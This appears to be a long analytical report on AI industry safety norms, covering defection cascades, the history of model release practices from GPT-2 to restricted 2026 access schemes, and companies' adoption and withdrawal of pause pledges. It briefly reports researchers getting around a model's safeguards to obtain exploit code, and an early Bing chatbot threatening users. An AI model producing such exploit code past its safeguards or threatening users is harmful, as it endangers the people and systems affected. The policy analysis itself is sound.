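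A company's prestige could have the same effect as friendship. Suppose ten companies follow a safety rule, and each will abandon it once it counts a certain number of defectors. The thresholds, which are invented, are 0, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The company with threshold 0 defects first. If the others count it as one defector, none of them defects, because they are all waiting for at least three.

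If they count it as three because of its standing, all ten defect:

| Round | Thresholds of the companies that defect | Total defectors | Total as the others count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 and 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 and 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 and 9 | 9 | 11 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

The company with threshold 10 has only nine rivals, so it would never defect if each rival counted as one. The leader's extra weight therefore matters at the end of the cascade as well as at the beginning.

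But standing is not enough by itself. If the two companies with threshold 3 had waited for 4 instead, the prestigious company would have defected alone. If the prestigious company had been the one with threshold 7, its standing would have made no difference, because an ordinary company would have gone first and nobody would have followed. This agrees with Watts and Dodds's emphasis on the people who are influenced.

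The numbers in the illustration also make a full collapse look easier than it may be. When Granovetter simulated the effect of friendship on a crowd of 100 that would otherwise have stalled at one rioter, the riot rarely grew beyond five to ten people. But the people in his simulation had different friends, whereas the nine companies all give extra weight to the same one.

### Influence or competition?

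Some of this probably applies to AI companies. Some executives may follow a rule only to avoid criticism, while others may privately want a stricter rule but say nothing because their rivals seem uninterested. A respected company that acts first shows both groups what they can say or do without being punished for it. When the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in 2026, they may have made it easier for others to express that view.

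But Kuran assumes that each person is too unimportant to affect the outcome, so he considers only reputation and conscience as motives. A frontier developer knows that its own decision may determine whether a norm survives. The stakes also differ, since the participants in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiments were deciding about a dollar or two. *Threshold models of social influence* (2009) notes that much of the research concerns behaviour outside markets, where nobody loses customers by holding out.

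Suppose a leading AI company stops running a lengthy safety test and starts releasing its models a month earlier, and a rival then drops the same test. The rival's managers may have decided that skipping the test is now acceptable, or they may still think it is just as wrong but have lost too many customers to keep running it. Because the rival would drop the test in either case, its decision alone doesn't show that the first company changed its managers' view of what is acceptable. Both companies might also be responding to a common cause, as the American banks probably were after the 2024 election.

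To separate influence from competition, we would need to observe a company that looks up to the leader but does not compete with it for customers, such as a nonprofit laboratory or a firm in a different market. If that company also drops the test, and nothing else has changed, lost sales cannot be the reason. If only direct competitors drop the test, and they do so just as readily when they lose as much business to an obscure company, competition is the better explanation.

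Comparing public and private conduct is another way to tell social influence from competition. Social influence should mainly affect what outsiders can see, as it did in Pittsburgh. Competition gives a company a reason to cut any safeguard that takes time or money, including those outsiders can't see. Evaluators who work inside several companies could compare visible and hidden safeguards before and after a prominent company defects. A company that had quietly skipped a test for months, and admitted it only once the prominent company had done the same, would look much like the participants who hid their views until they heard that Trump had won.

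Finally, researchers could measure disapproval directly. If employees and customers object less when a second company skips the test than they did when the leader skipped it, the norm has weakened, even if the second company acted only to protect its sales. Press coverage would be a less reliable measure, since reporters may lose interest in a story they have already covered.

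## How did fast public release of AI models become acceptable?

In 2019 OpenAI kept a language model from the public for almost nine months because it feared people would misuse it. Four years later, Microsoft and Google were hurrying to release far more capable models. Caution about who gets a model, and when, partly returned in 2026.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model was trained on about eight million web pages and could continue any passage of text. Its best output read as if a person had written it. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how a model behaves. Researchers often published their weights so that others could check and extend their work, but OpenAI released only a much smaller version. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019),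 it warned that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam.

OpenAI was not sure its decision was right, but it said that AI researchers would "eventually need to tackle the issue of publication norms". It was acting as a norm entrepreneur as well as a developer. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on November 5. Meanwhile, it gave selected researchers early access to the larger versions to study misuse and how to detect machine-written text.

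Many researchers objected. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Hugh Zhang, in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which he thought had done limited harm because everyone knew photographs could be faked. On this view, keeping the model secret would only delay people learning that text could be faked too.

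Other people could also copy the model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had built his own version and would publish it, but OpenAI's example persuaded him not to. He wrote that GPT-2 itself mattered less than having shared safety norms before somebody built something truly dangerous. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer science graduates of Brown University, were not persuaded, and in August they published a replica that took about $50,000 worth of computing.

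When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell had found that readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely higher than the 6.72 they gave the previous version's. OpenAI also noted that other groups had begun releasing their models in stages.

The lack of misuse does not show whether the delay helped or was unnecessary. GPT-2 may have been too weak to help propagandists much. Delaying was also easier for OpenAI because it had no commercial product and no customers to lose to a rival.

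### Control through an interface

With GPT-3, a model about a hundred times larger than GPT-2, OpenAI changed its approach and kept the weights to itself. From June 2020, customers could use the model only through an application programming interface (API), which let their software send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's reply. The company explained that this arrangement let it tighten access if a use turned out to be harmful, which is impossible once people have downloaded a model. Customers joined a waiting list and needed approval before launching a product. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021.

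An API also lets a company charge for each use. Staged release had lost OpenAI goodwill and earned it nothing, whereas controlled access protected both the public and the company's revenue. This probably helps explain why controlled access lasted.

By 2022 several companies sold access to language models, and each had its own rules. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) at Stanford called for shared standards and proposed a board to review how developers give researchers access. In June, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs jointly recommended that providers publish rules against misuse, enforce them through measures such as content filters and monitoring, test their models for weaknesses and share what they learned. Anthropic and Google's cloud division expressed support.

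The recommendations were mostly about supervising customers. They set no level of danger at which a provider should withhold a model, so a company could follow all of them and still release models as fast as it liked.

### ChatGPT and its rivals

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, free to anyone who registered. Developers could already use similar models through the API, but ChatGPT made them easy for everyone else to use. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, Roose (2023) reported that OpenAI's leaders had worried that rivals would release chatbots first, and that staff had about two weeks to get ChatGPT ready. A million people registered within five days of its release.

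Google had comparable technology but chose not to release it. It described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 but offered no public demonstration, citing concerns about safety and bias. Two of the engineers behind Meena and its successor, LaMDA, pressed for a public release and left in 2021 after executives turned them down, according to Kruppa and Schechner (2023) in *How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening*.

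Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google's leaders were still arguing for caution. At a staff meeting, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said that Google had more "reputational risk" than a startup and had to move more conservatively (Elias, 2022, *Google execs warn company's reputation could suffer if it moves too fast on AI-chat technology*).

By January the company had changed its policy. *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* (Grant, 2023) described an internal presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. The company also planned a "green lane" to speed up its reviews of whether new products were fair and ethical. It announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, 2023, and began giving the public access in the United States and Britain on March 21.

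Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine the day after the Bard announcement. Bing had a small share of the search market, so Microsoft had much less to lose than Google. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (Grant and Weise, 2023) quotes an internal email in which a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error in this moment" to worry about problems the company could fix later. Within days of the launch, the chatbot had threatened some users and told Roose that it loved him. Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, then began to relax the limit the following week.

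Competition explains most of this change. ChatGPT threatened search advertising, which supplied most of Google's revenue. It probably hadn't persuaded Google's managers that chatbots were safe, because they called for caution two weeks after its release. Some of Google's reviewers still thought Bard was unready in March.

Social influence probably made it easier for Google to release Bard, because Google feared embarrassment and the public had been forgiving about ChatGPT's many false statements. That forgiveness did not fully extend to Google, whose parent company lost about $100 billion in market value on February 8 after people noticed an error in an advertisement for Bard. Google still opened Bard to the public six weeks later, which suggests that its managers feared falling behind more than they feared criticism.

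Anthropic had another reason for releasing its model. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Withholding Claude achieved less once others had released similar models. A company can therefore abandon a restraint even if it has lost no customers and its view of what is right hasn't changed.

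OpenAI defended fast release as a form of caution, which it called iterative deployment. It argued that frequent releases would give society time to adjust and that real use would expose problems that laboratory testing could not. GPT-2's staged release in 2019 was also meant to help people learn, but OpenAI did much of the learning before releasing the full model to the public, whereas after ChatGPT the public took part in the testing.

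### The case for downloadable models

Some developers rejected controlled access altogether and released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot take them back or monitor how people use them.

Stability AI, a London company, released the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022. OpenAI was then admitting people to its own image generator, DALL-E 2, from a waiting list, which it dropped five weeks later. OpenAI credited improved safeguards, but by then a waiting list kept few people from the technology. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, which users could easily remove. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were using openly available models to make images of child sexual abuse.

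Meta began more cautiously with Llama, offering the weights in February 2023 to researchers who applied for them. Somebody leaked them online within about a week. In July, Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use commercially. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that customers could adapt an open model to their needs, keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier, and that outsiders could find flaws its developer had missed. He also admitted that Meta had a commercial motive, since it did not want to build its products on technology its competitors controlled.

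Zuckerberg's case has merit, because independent researchers can study an open-weight model's inner workings without asking permission, and a small country or a university can use one without accepting a foreign company's terms. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that critics should measure marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. They found too little evidence to estimate it for most kinds of misuse. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) accepted many of the benefits but thought that some future models would be too dangerous to release with open weights. The two positions are compatible, since the marginal risk of an open model grows as models become more capable.

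In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that nearly matched OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and programming tests. Eleven days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. Such an apology is evidence of a norm by Finnemore and Sikkink's test.

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, on August 5, 2025. Altman had delayed them for more safety tests because nobody can recall published weights. OpenAI also tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible by training it further on biology and hacking, and found that even this version was less capable than o3, a model it already sold through its API. Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and kept its weights private. The release of R1 had led OpenAI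 to publish a good model, but not its best one. A week before these releases, Zuckerberg had written that Meta would also need to be careful about what it made open.

### Mythos and restricted access

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system. Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic instead gave access to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

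Anthropic's rules did not require this, and the model's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the company's safety framework. Some of those left out accepted it, including the independent developer Simon Willison, who called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". The reaction to GPT-2 had been much more hostile, perhaps because OpenAI had warned mainly of possible misuse, while Anthropic could point to actual flaws.

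OpenAI already had a different scheme. In February, its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) had announced that trusted users would get easier access to its models' cybersecurity abilities. A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI expanded the scheme to thousands of people and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted users only. This was a version of a public model that refused fewer security requests. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It did not name Anthropic, which had just chosen its partners centrally.

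Anthropic had estimated that other companies would need six to 18 months to release a model with abilities similar to Mythos's. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on April 30 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) adds that GPT-5.5 did better on a range of shorter tasks. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but they show that defenders' head start was much shorter than Anthropic had expected.

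OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-5.5 to the public with strict safeguards that held back some of its abilities, and reserved only the less guarded versions for vetted users. Anthropic kept its similarly capable model from the public entirely.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic soon adopted a similar division. On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners.

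On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everybody. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The government did not publish its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out, so most of what is known about its reasons comes from Anthropic, which objected to the order.

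By Anthropic's account, the government had learned that researchers at Amazon, one of the companies using Mythos, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including some of its own weaker models and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer known for open-weight models, could write the same code. If so, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers.

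Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release. It said the law should set out a transparent and fair process for doing so, and that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, it contested the norm's application rather than its validity.

The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this "a fragile truce". Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to expand the government's early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security. The episode strengthened an argument for openness, because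 nobody could have switched off a downloaded model overnight.

The government took a different approach to OpenAI's next model, asking the company in late June to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". After further government tests, OpenAI announced on July 7 that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9.

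A White House official then denied that the administration had given OpenAI permission, saying that companies did not need any. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the official cited a June 2 executive order that bars mandatory federal licensing of AI models. Formally, then, OpenAI had complied with the government's request voluntarily. But the request came less than two weeks after the government forced a competitor's product off the market, and OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse.

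### Release in late 2026

OpenAI slowed the release of its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, without a known government order. It did so to add safety tests after deciding that the model might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. At that level, a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. On September 3, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations and gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Business customers and subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month began to get the model the next day, as Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*.

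On October 6 Anthropic replaced its invited group with three levels of access, for which security teams could apply. This resembles OpenAI's scheme from earlier in the year, but Anthropic had already promised a verification programme for security professionals in April. OpenAI had introduced trusted access two months before Mythos, so it didn't simply copy Anthropic either. Anthropic went further than OpenAI in April by withholding an entire model, and the timing of OpenAI's expansion a week later suggests a response. But both companies faced the same danger and were talking to the same government, so they might have arrived at similar rules independently.

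By late 2026 both companies were selling a guarded version of their best technology widely and reserving the most dangerous abilities for vetted customers. This norm restricts access more than the one ChatGPT established, but it covers only some abilities and does not bind developers who publish their weights. The older practice of delaying releases has returned to a much lesser extent. The public waited almost nine months for the full GPT-2, while some of OpenAI's subscribers waited one day for Astra.

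## Why did AI companies promise to pause at danger thresholds, and why did they withdraw the promise?

Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026, though none of its own rules required it to. Six weeks earlier, the company had withdrawn its pledge to pause if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards in place. Anthropic had been the first company to publish such a pledge, in September 2023, and others had copied it.

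### From an open letter to twelve frameworks

The Future of Life Institute brought the idea of a pause to wide attention in March 2023 with an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but no leading developer stopped. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Neither document established a norm by Jurkovich's criteria, because the companies did not accept the task set out in the letter and the statement did not assign a task to anyone.

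In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. A year later, nine more had joined. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company test models before release, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They did not promise to hold back a model that did badly on the tests.

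Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls working with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of a pause pledge and pitch it to companies. They were acting as norm entrepreneurs, and they framed the pause as conditional, so people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was could still agree that a company should stop if it found a danger it could not control.

In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The pledge won Anthropic praise, including from an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, which greeted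 it with "Yay Anthropic". OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments they would publish frameworks of this kind. Four more signed afterwards. In the extreme case, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Each company would choose its own thresholds and publish them before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks that month. xAI published a draft consisting largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

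Twelve companies had frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not published one. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Only six companies' frameworks did both: Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's, Meta's, Microsoft's and that of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. Cohere's framework did neither.

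In Finnemore and Sikkink's model, the open letters and METR's campaign belong to the emergence stage. At Seoul, companies and governments put the norm into an international document, which usually happens before a tipping point. The rush of early 2025 coincided with a deadline that governments had set, so although it resembles the start of a cascade, it is better evidence of official pressure than of companies copying one another. A company could also meet the deadline simply by publishing something.

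### How a pause pledge works

A company first defines a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model too dangerous for the existing safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. The company then tests each new model for that ability, usually during training and again before release. Testers have to draw out everything the model can do, because a careless test would make it look safer than it is.

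If the model crosses the threshold, the company must put stronger safeguards in place, and it must halt if they aren't ready. For the biological threshold, these safeguards included better protection against theft of the weights and filters that block dangerous requests. Under OpenAI's two-level framework, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

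A promise to pause can be useful even if no pause happens. Karnofsky calls it a "forcing function", because a company that would be embarrassed to miss its own standard will work hard to get the safeguards ready.

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the biological threshold, so it activated the stronger safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to biological misuse without something very much like the policy. The filters needed work from many departments with other priorities, and the written goal helped him and his colleagues get it.

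But Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet. Eight days before activating it, the company amended a footnote so that the security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders (its own more skilled employees). The standard had previously excluded only insiders working for a foreign state. On the day of the launch, a critic published a post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

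Companies did more than adopt the norm in writing, since they built safeguards that their frameworks called for. But by February 2026, no company had announced that it had stopped training a model for crossing a threshold.

### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a company relax a safeguard if rivals proceed without it. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen frameworks compared a model's risk with that of competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. Four of them had the clearest wording:

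| Framework | Wording |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | If another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Certain measures would protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection" |
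| Meta, February 2025 | A model reached the critical threshold only if a disaster "would not occur without this particular model" |

OpenAI attached the most conditions. It would have to rigorously confirm that the other model existed, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic promised that if it used its clause, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

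These clauses spread quickly. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception to cover any developer that passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose first frameworks had no such clause, added their own within about six months.

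In a competitor clause, a company announces in advance what Granovetter called a threshold, the number of others who must do something before it will do the same. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses, one rival going ahead without comparable safeguards could be enough for the company to relax its own. Google DeepMind came close to saying that some measures were worth adopting only if everyone adopted them, but if every company waits for all the others, none will adopt them.

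Anthropic and OpenAI justified their clauses by arguing that strict safeguards achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues accept that this sounds reasonable, but doubt that a company could know that a rival's model was as capable as its own and had weaker safeguards. Companies struggle to test even their own models, and they keep some of their safeguards secret. Even if a company could know this, a terrorist might not know which model was least protected, or might do more damage by using two models together.

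Even accurate comparisons could lower standards over time. Each company might correctly judge that its own change adds little risk, while the changes together add a lot. Williams and colleagues point out that this reasoning would sound strange in aviation, where it is hard to imagine a company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

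Anthropic replaced its policy on February 24, 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, show the main differences.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | "A public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | A promise to delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals |
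| Competitors | Strong future safeguards by default, which Anthropic could lower if a rival lacked them | Weaker future safeguards by default, which Anthropic would raise if rivals did or if it had a clear lead |
| Theft of weights by foreign states | A stricter security standard for more capable models, never fully defined | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that the risks were acceptable, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Safety goals and public reporting, once a model could double the pace of AI progress |
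| Public reporting | Mainly a report with each new model | Also an assessment of overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic still promised to delay in two situations, both involving a model powerful enough to double the pace of AI progress. If no competitor was close to having one, Anthropic would wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost its lead. If every competitor with such a model could make that argument, Anthropic would wait until it could too. The policy did not promise a delay if at least one close rival had weak safeguards. Anthropic wrote that this case had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

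Anthropic did not remove any safeguard already in place, and it promised to keep its filters against biological weapons at least as strong as they were. The new risk reports also cover some models that the company uses only internally. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a model of the most powerful kind and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

### The reasons for the change

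Anthropic's official explanation was a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all showed restraint, but a company that did so alone would lose out. Anthropic wrote that if a careful company stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns.

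Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger and persuade governments to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant the company could no longer argue that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and developers have more powerful models by the time such trials finish. American politics had also turned against regulation. The security measures needed for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, a research institute, had concluded that nobody could yet meet its highest security standard.

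Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for the change for about a year. He emphasised flaws in the old policy's design more than competition or politics. The next safety level would probably have required Anthropic to protect its models against foreign intelligence services. He saw no way to do that within two years without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Staff therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", in words quoted by Gallagher. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under this pressure, but he expected the pressure to grow.

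These explanations partly conflict. The policy describes a collective action problem, but Karnofsky writes that he doesn't see the race to build powerful AI as a coordination problem. He also says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He wanted them to speed up safety work and give governments something to build on. METR's original proposal included an escape clause for cases where other developers rushed ahead.

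### The critics

Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken a promise. He asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. In a LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's essay, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

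A third objection in that discussion was about money. Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic sold shares to the public, and Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These interests are a reason to give more weight to people without a stake in the company, though they do not make Amodei's and Karnofsky's arguments wrong.

Williams and Freund are closer to that position. They first reacted negatively to Anthropic dropping its pledge, because a company that breaks a pause pledge attracts far more scrutiny than one that publishes a report admitting high risk. On reflection, they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have honored. They argue that if Anthropic had left the pledge in place and relied on its escape clause, it would have had an incentive to describe any added risk as small. They still worried that other companies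 would weaken their own promises without adding new reports.

Both sides are partly right about whether the old promise was binding. The pledge was always conditional because it had a written escape clause. But the clause was in a footnote, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone. To invoke the clause, Anthropic would have had to identify a rival with weaker safeguards, admit the overall danger and press for regulation. By rewriting the policy instead, it avoided having to show that the clause's conditions had been met.

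By Jurkovich's test, the anger is evidence that a norm existed, at least among people who follow AI safety closely. Panke and Petersohn's account also fits reasonably well. They expect a precise norm to disappear when its environment changes, and Anthropic's pledge was precise by industry standards. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, Anthropic was disputing the norm's validity, because it argued that no company should have to pause alone. It still argued that the whole industry should take the same precautions.

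### Can one company's promise reduce risk?

Anthropic's argument is strongest when the danger is that someone will seek help with a weapon, because that person can choose the least protected model available. If several models are equally capable, one company's restraint may only send that person to a competitor.

The argument is weaker for accidents, such as a chatbot encouraging users to harm themselves, because fewer people come to harm when fewer people use the chatbot, whatever rivals do. It is also weaker when a developer might lose control of its own model, because each additional developer adds a separate chance of disaster. Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each carry a 1% chance of such an event, which together carry almost twice the risk of one.

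If their example is extended to five developers, each with an independent 1% risk of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If one developer stops, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. But if the other four then hurry to take its customers, and the risk from each rises to 1.25%, the total returns to 4.9% and the pause has achieved nothing. The percentages are invented, but they show that a pause can be worthwhile only if it does not make the remaining companies much more careless.

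A pause might also influence others for the better. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have led governments to act. Karnofsky expects the opposite while the evidence is ambiguous, because people would think Anthropic was raising a false alarm. Neither prediction had been tested, because nobody had tried such a pause.

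There is better evidence that rivals copy safeguards that are less demanding than a pause. Anthropic says some companies adopted filters similar to its own to guard against biological weapons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he encourages such copying by asking recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own success, and it concerns practices that help a company hire, whereas a long pause might drive away researchers who want to work on the newest models.

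Finally, some legal systems reject the defence that a precaution would have made no difference. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved the worker. Some courts would still hold all five liable.

### How well have companies kept their promises?

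*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero, so the study measures whether outsiders can check a promise more than whether the company has kept it.

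*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, 2025) assessed the promises themselves. It scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, with a quotation and reasons for every score. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

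The scores are low partly because the companies were measured against methods that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop. But a company that combined the best practices from the twelve frameworks would have scored 51%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause. Stelling and colleagues warn that they assessed documents, not conduct, and that scoring involves subjective judgment. They also found that some commitments had already weakened without a clear justification before Anthropic's rewrite.

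The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to June 3 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic came first with a C+. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks in general.

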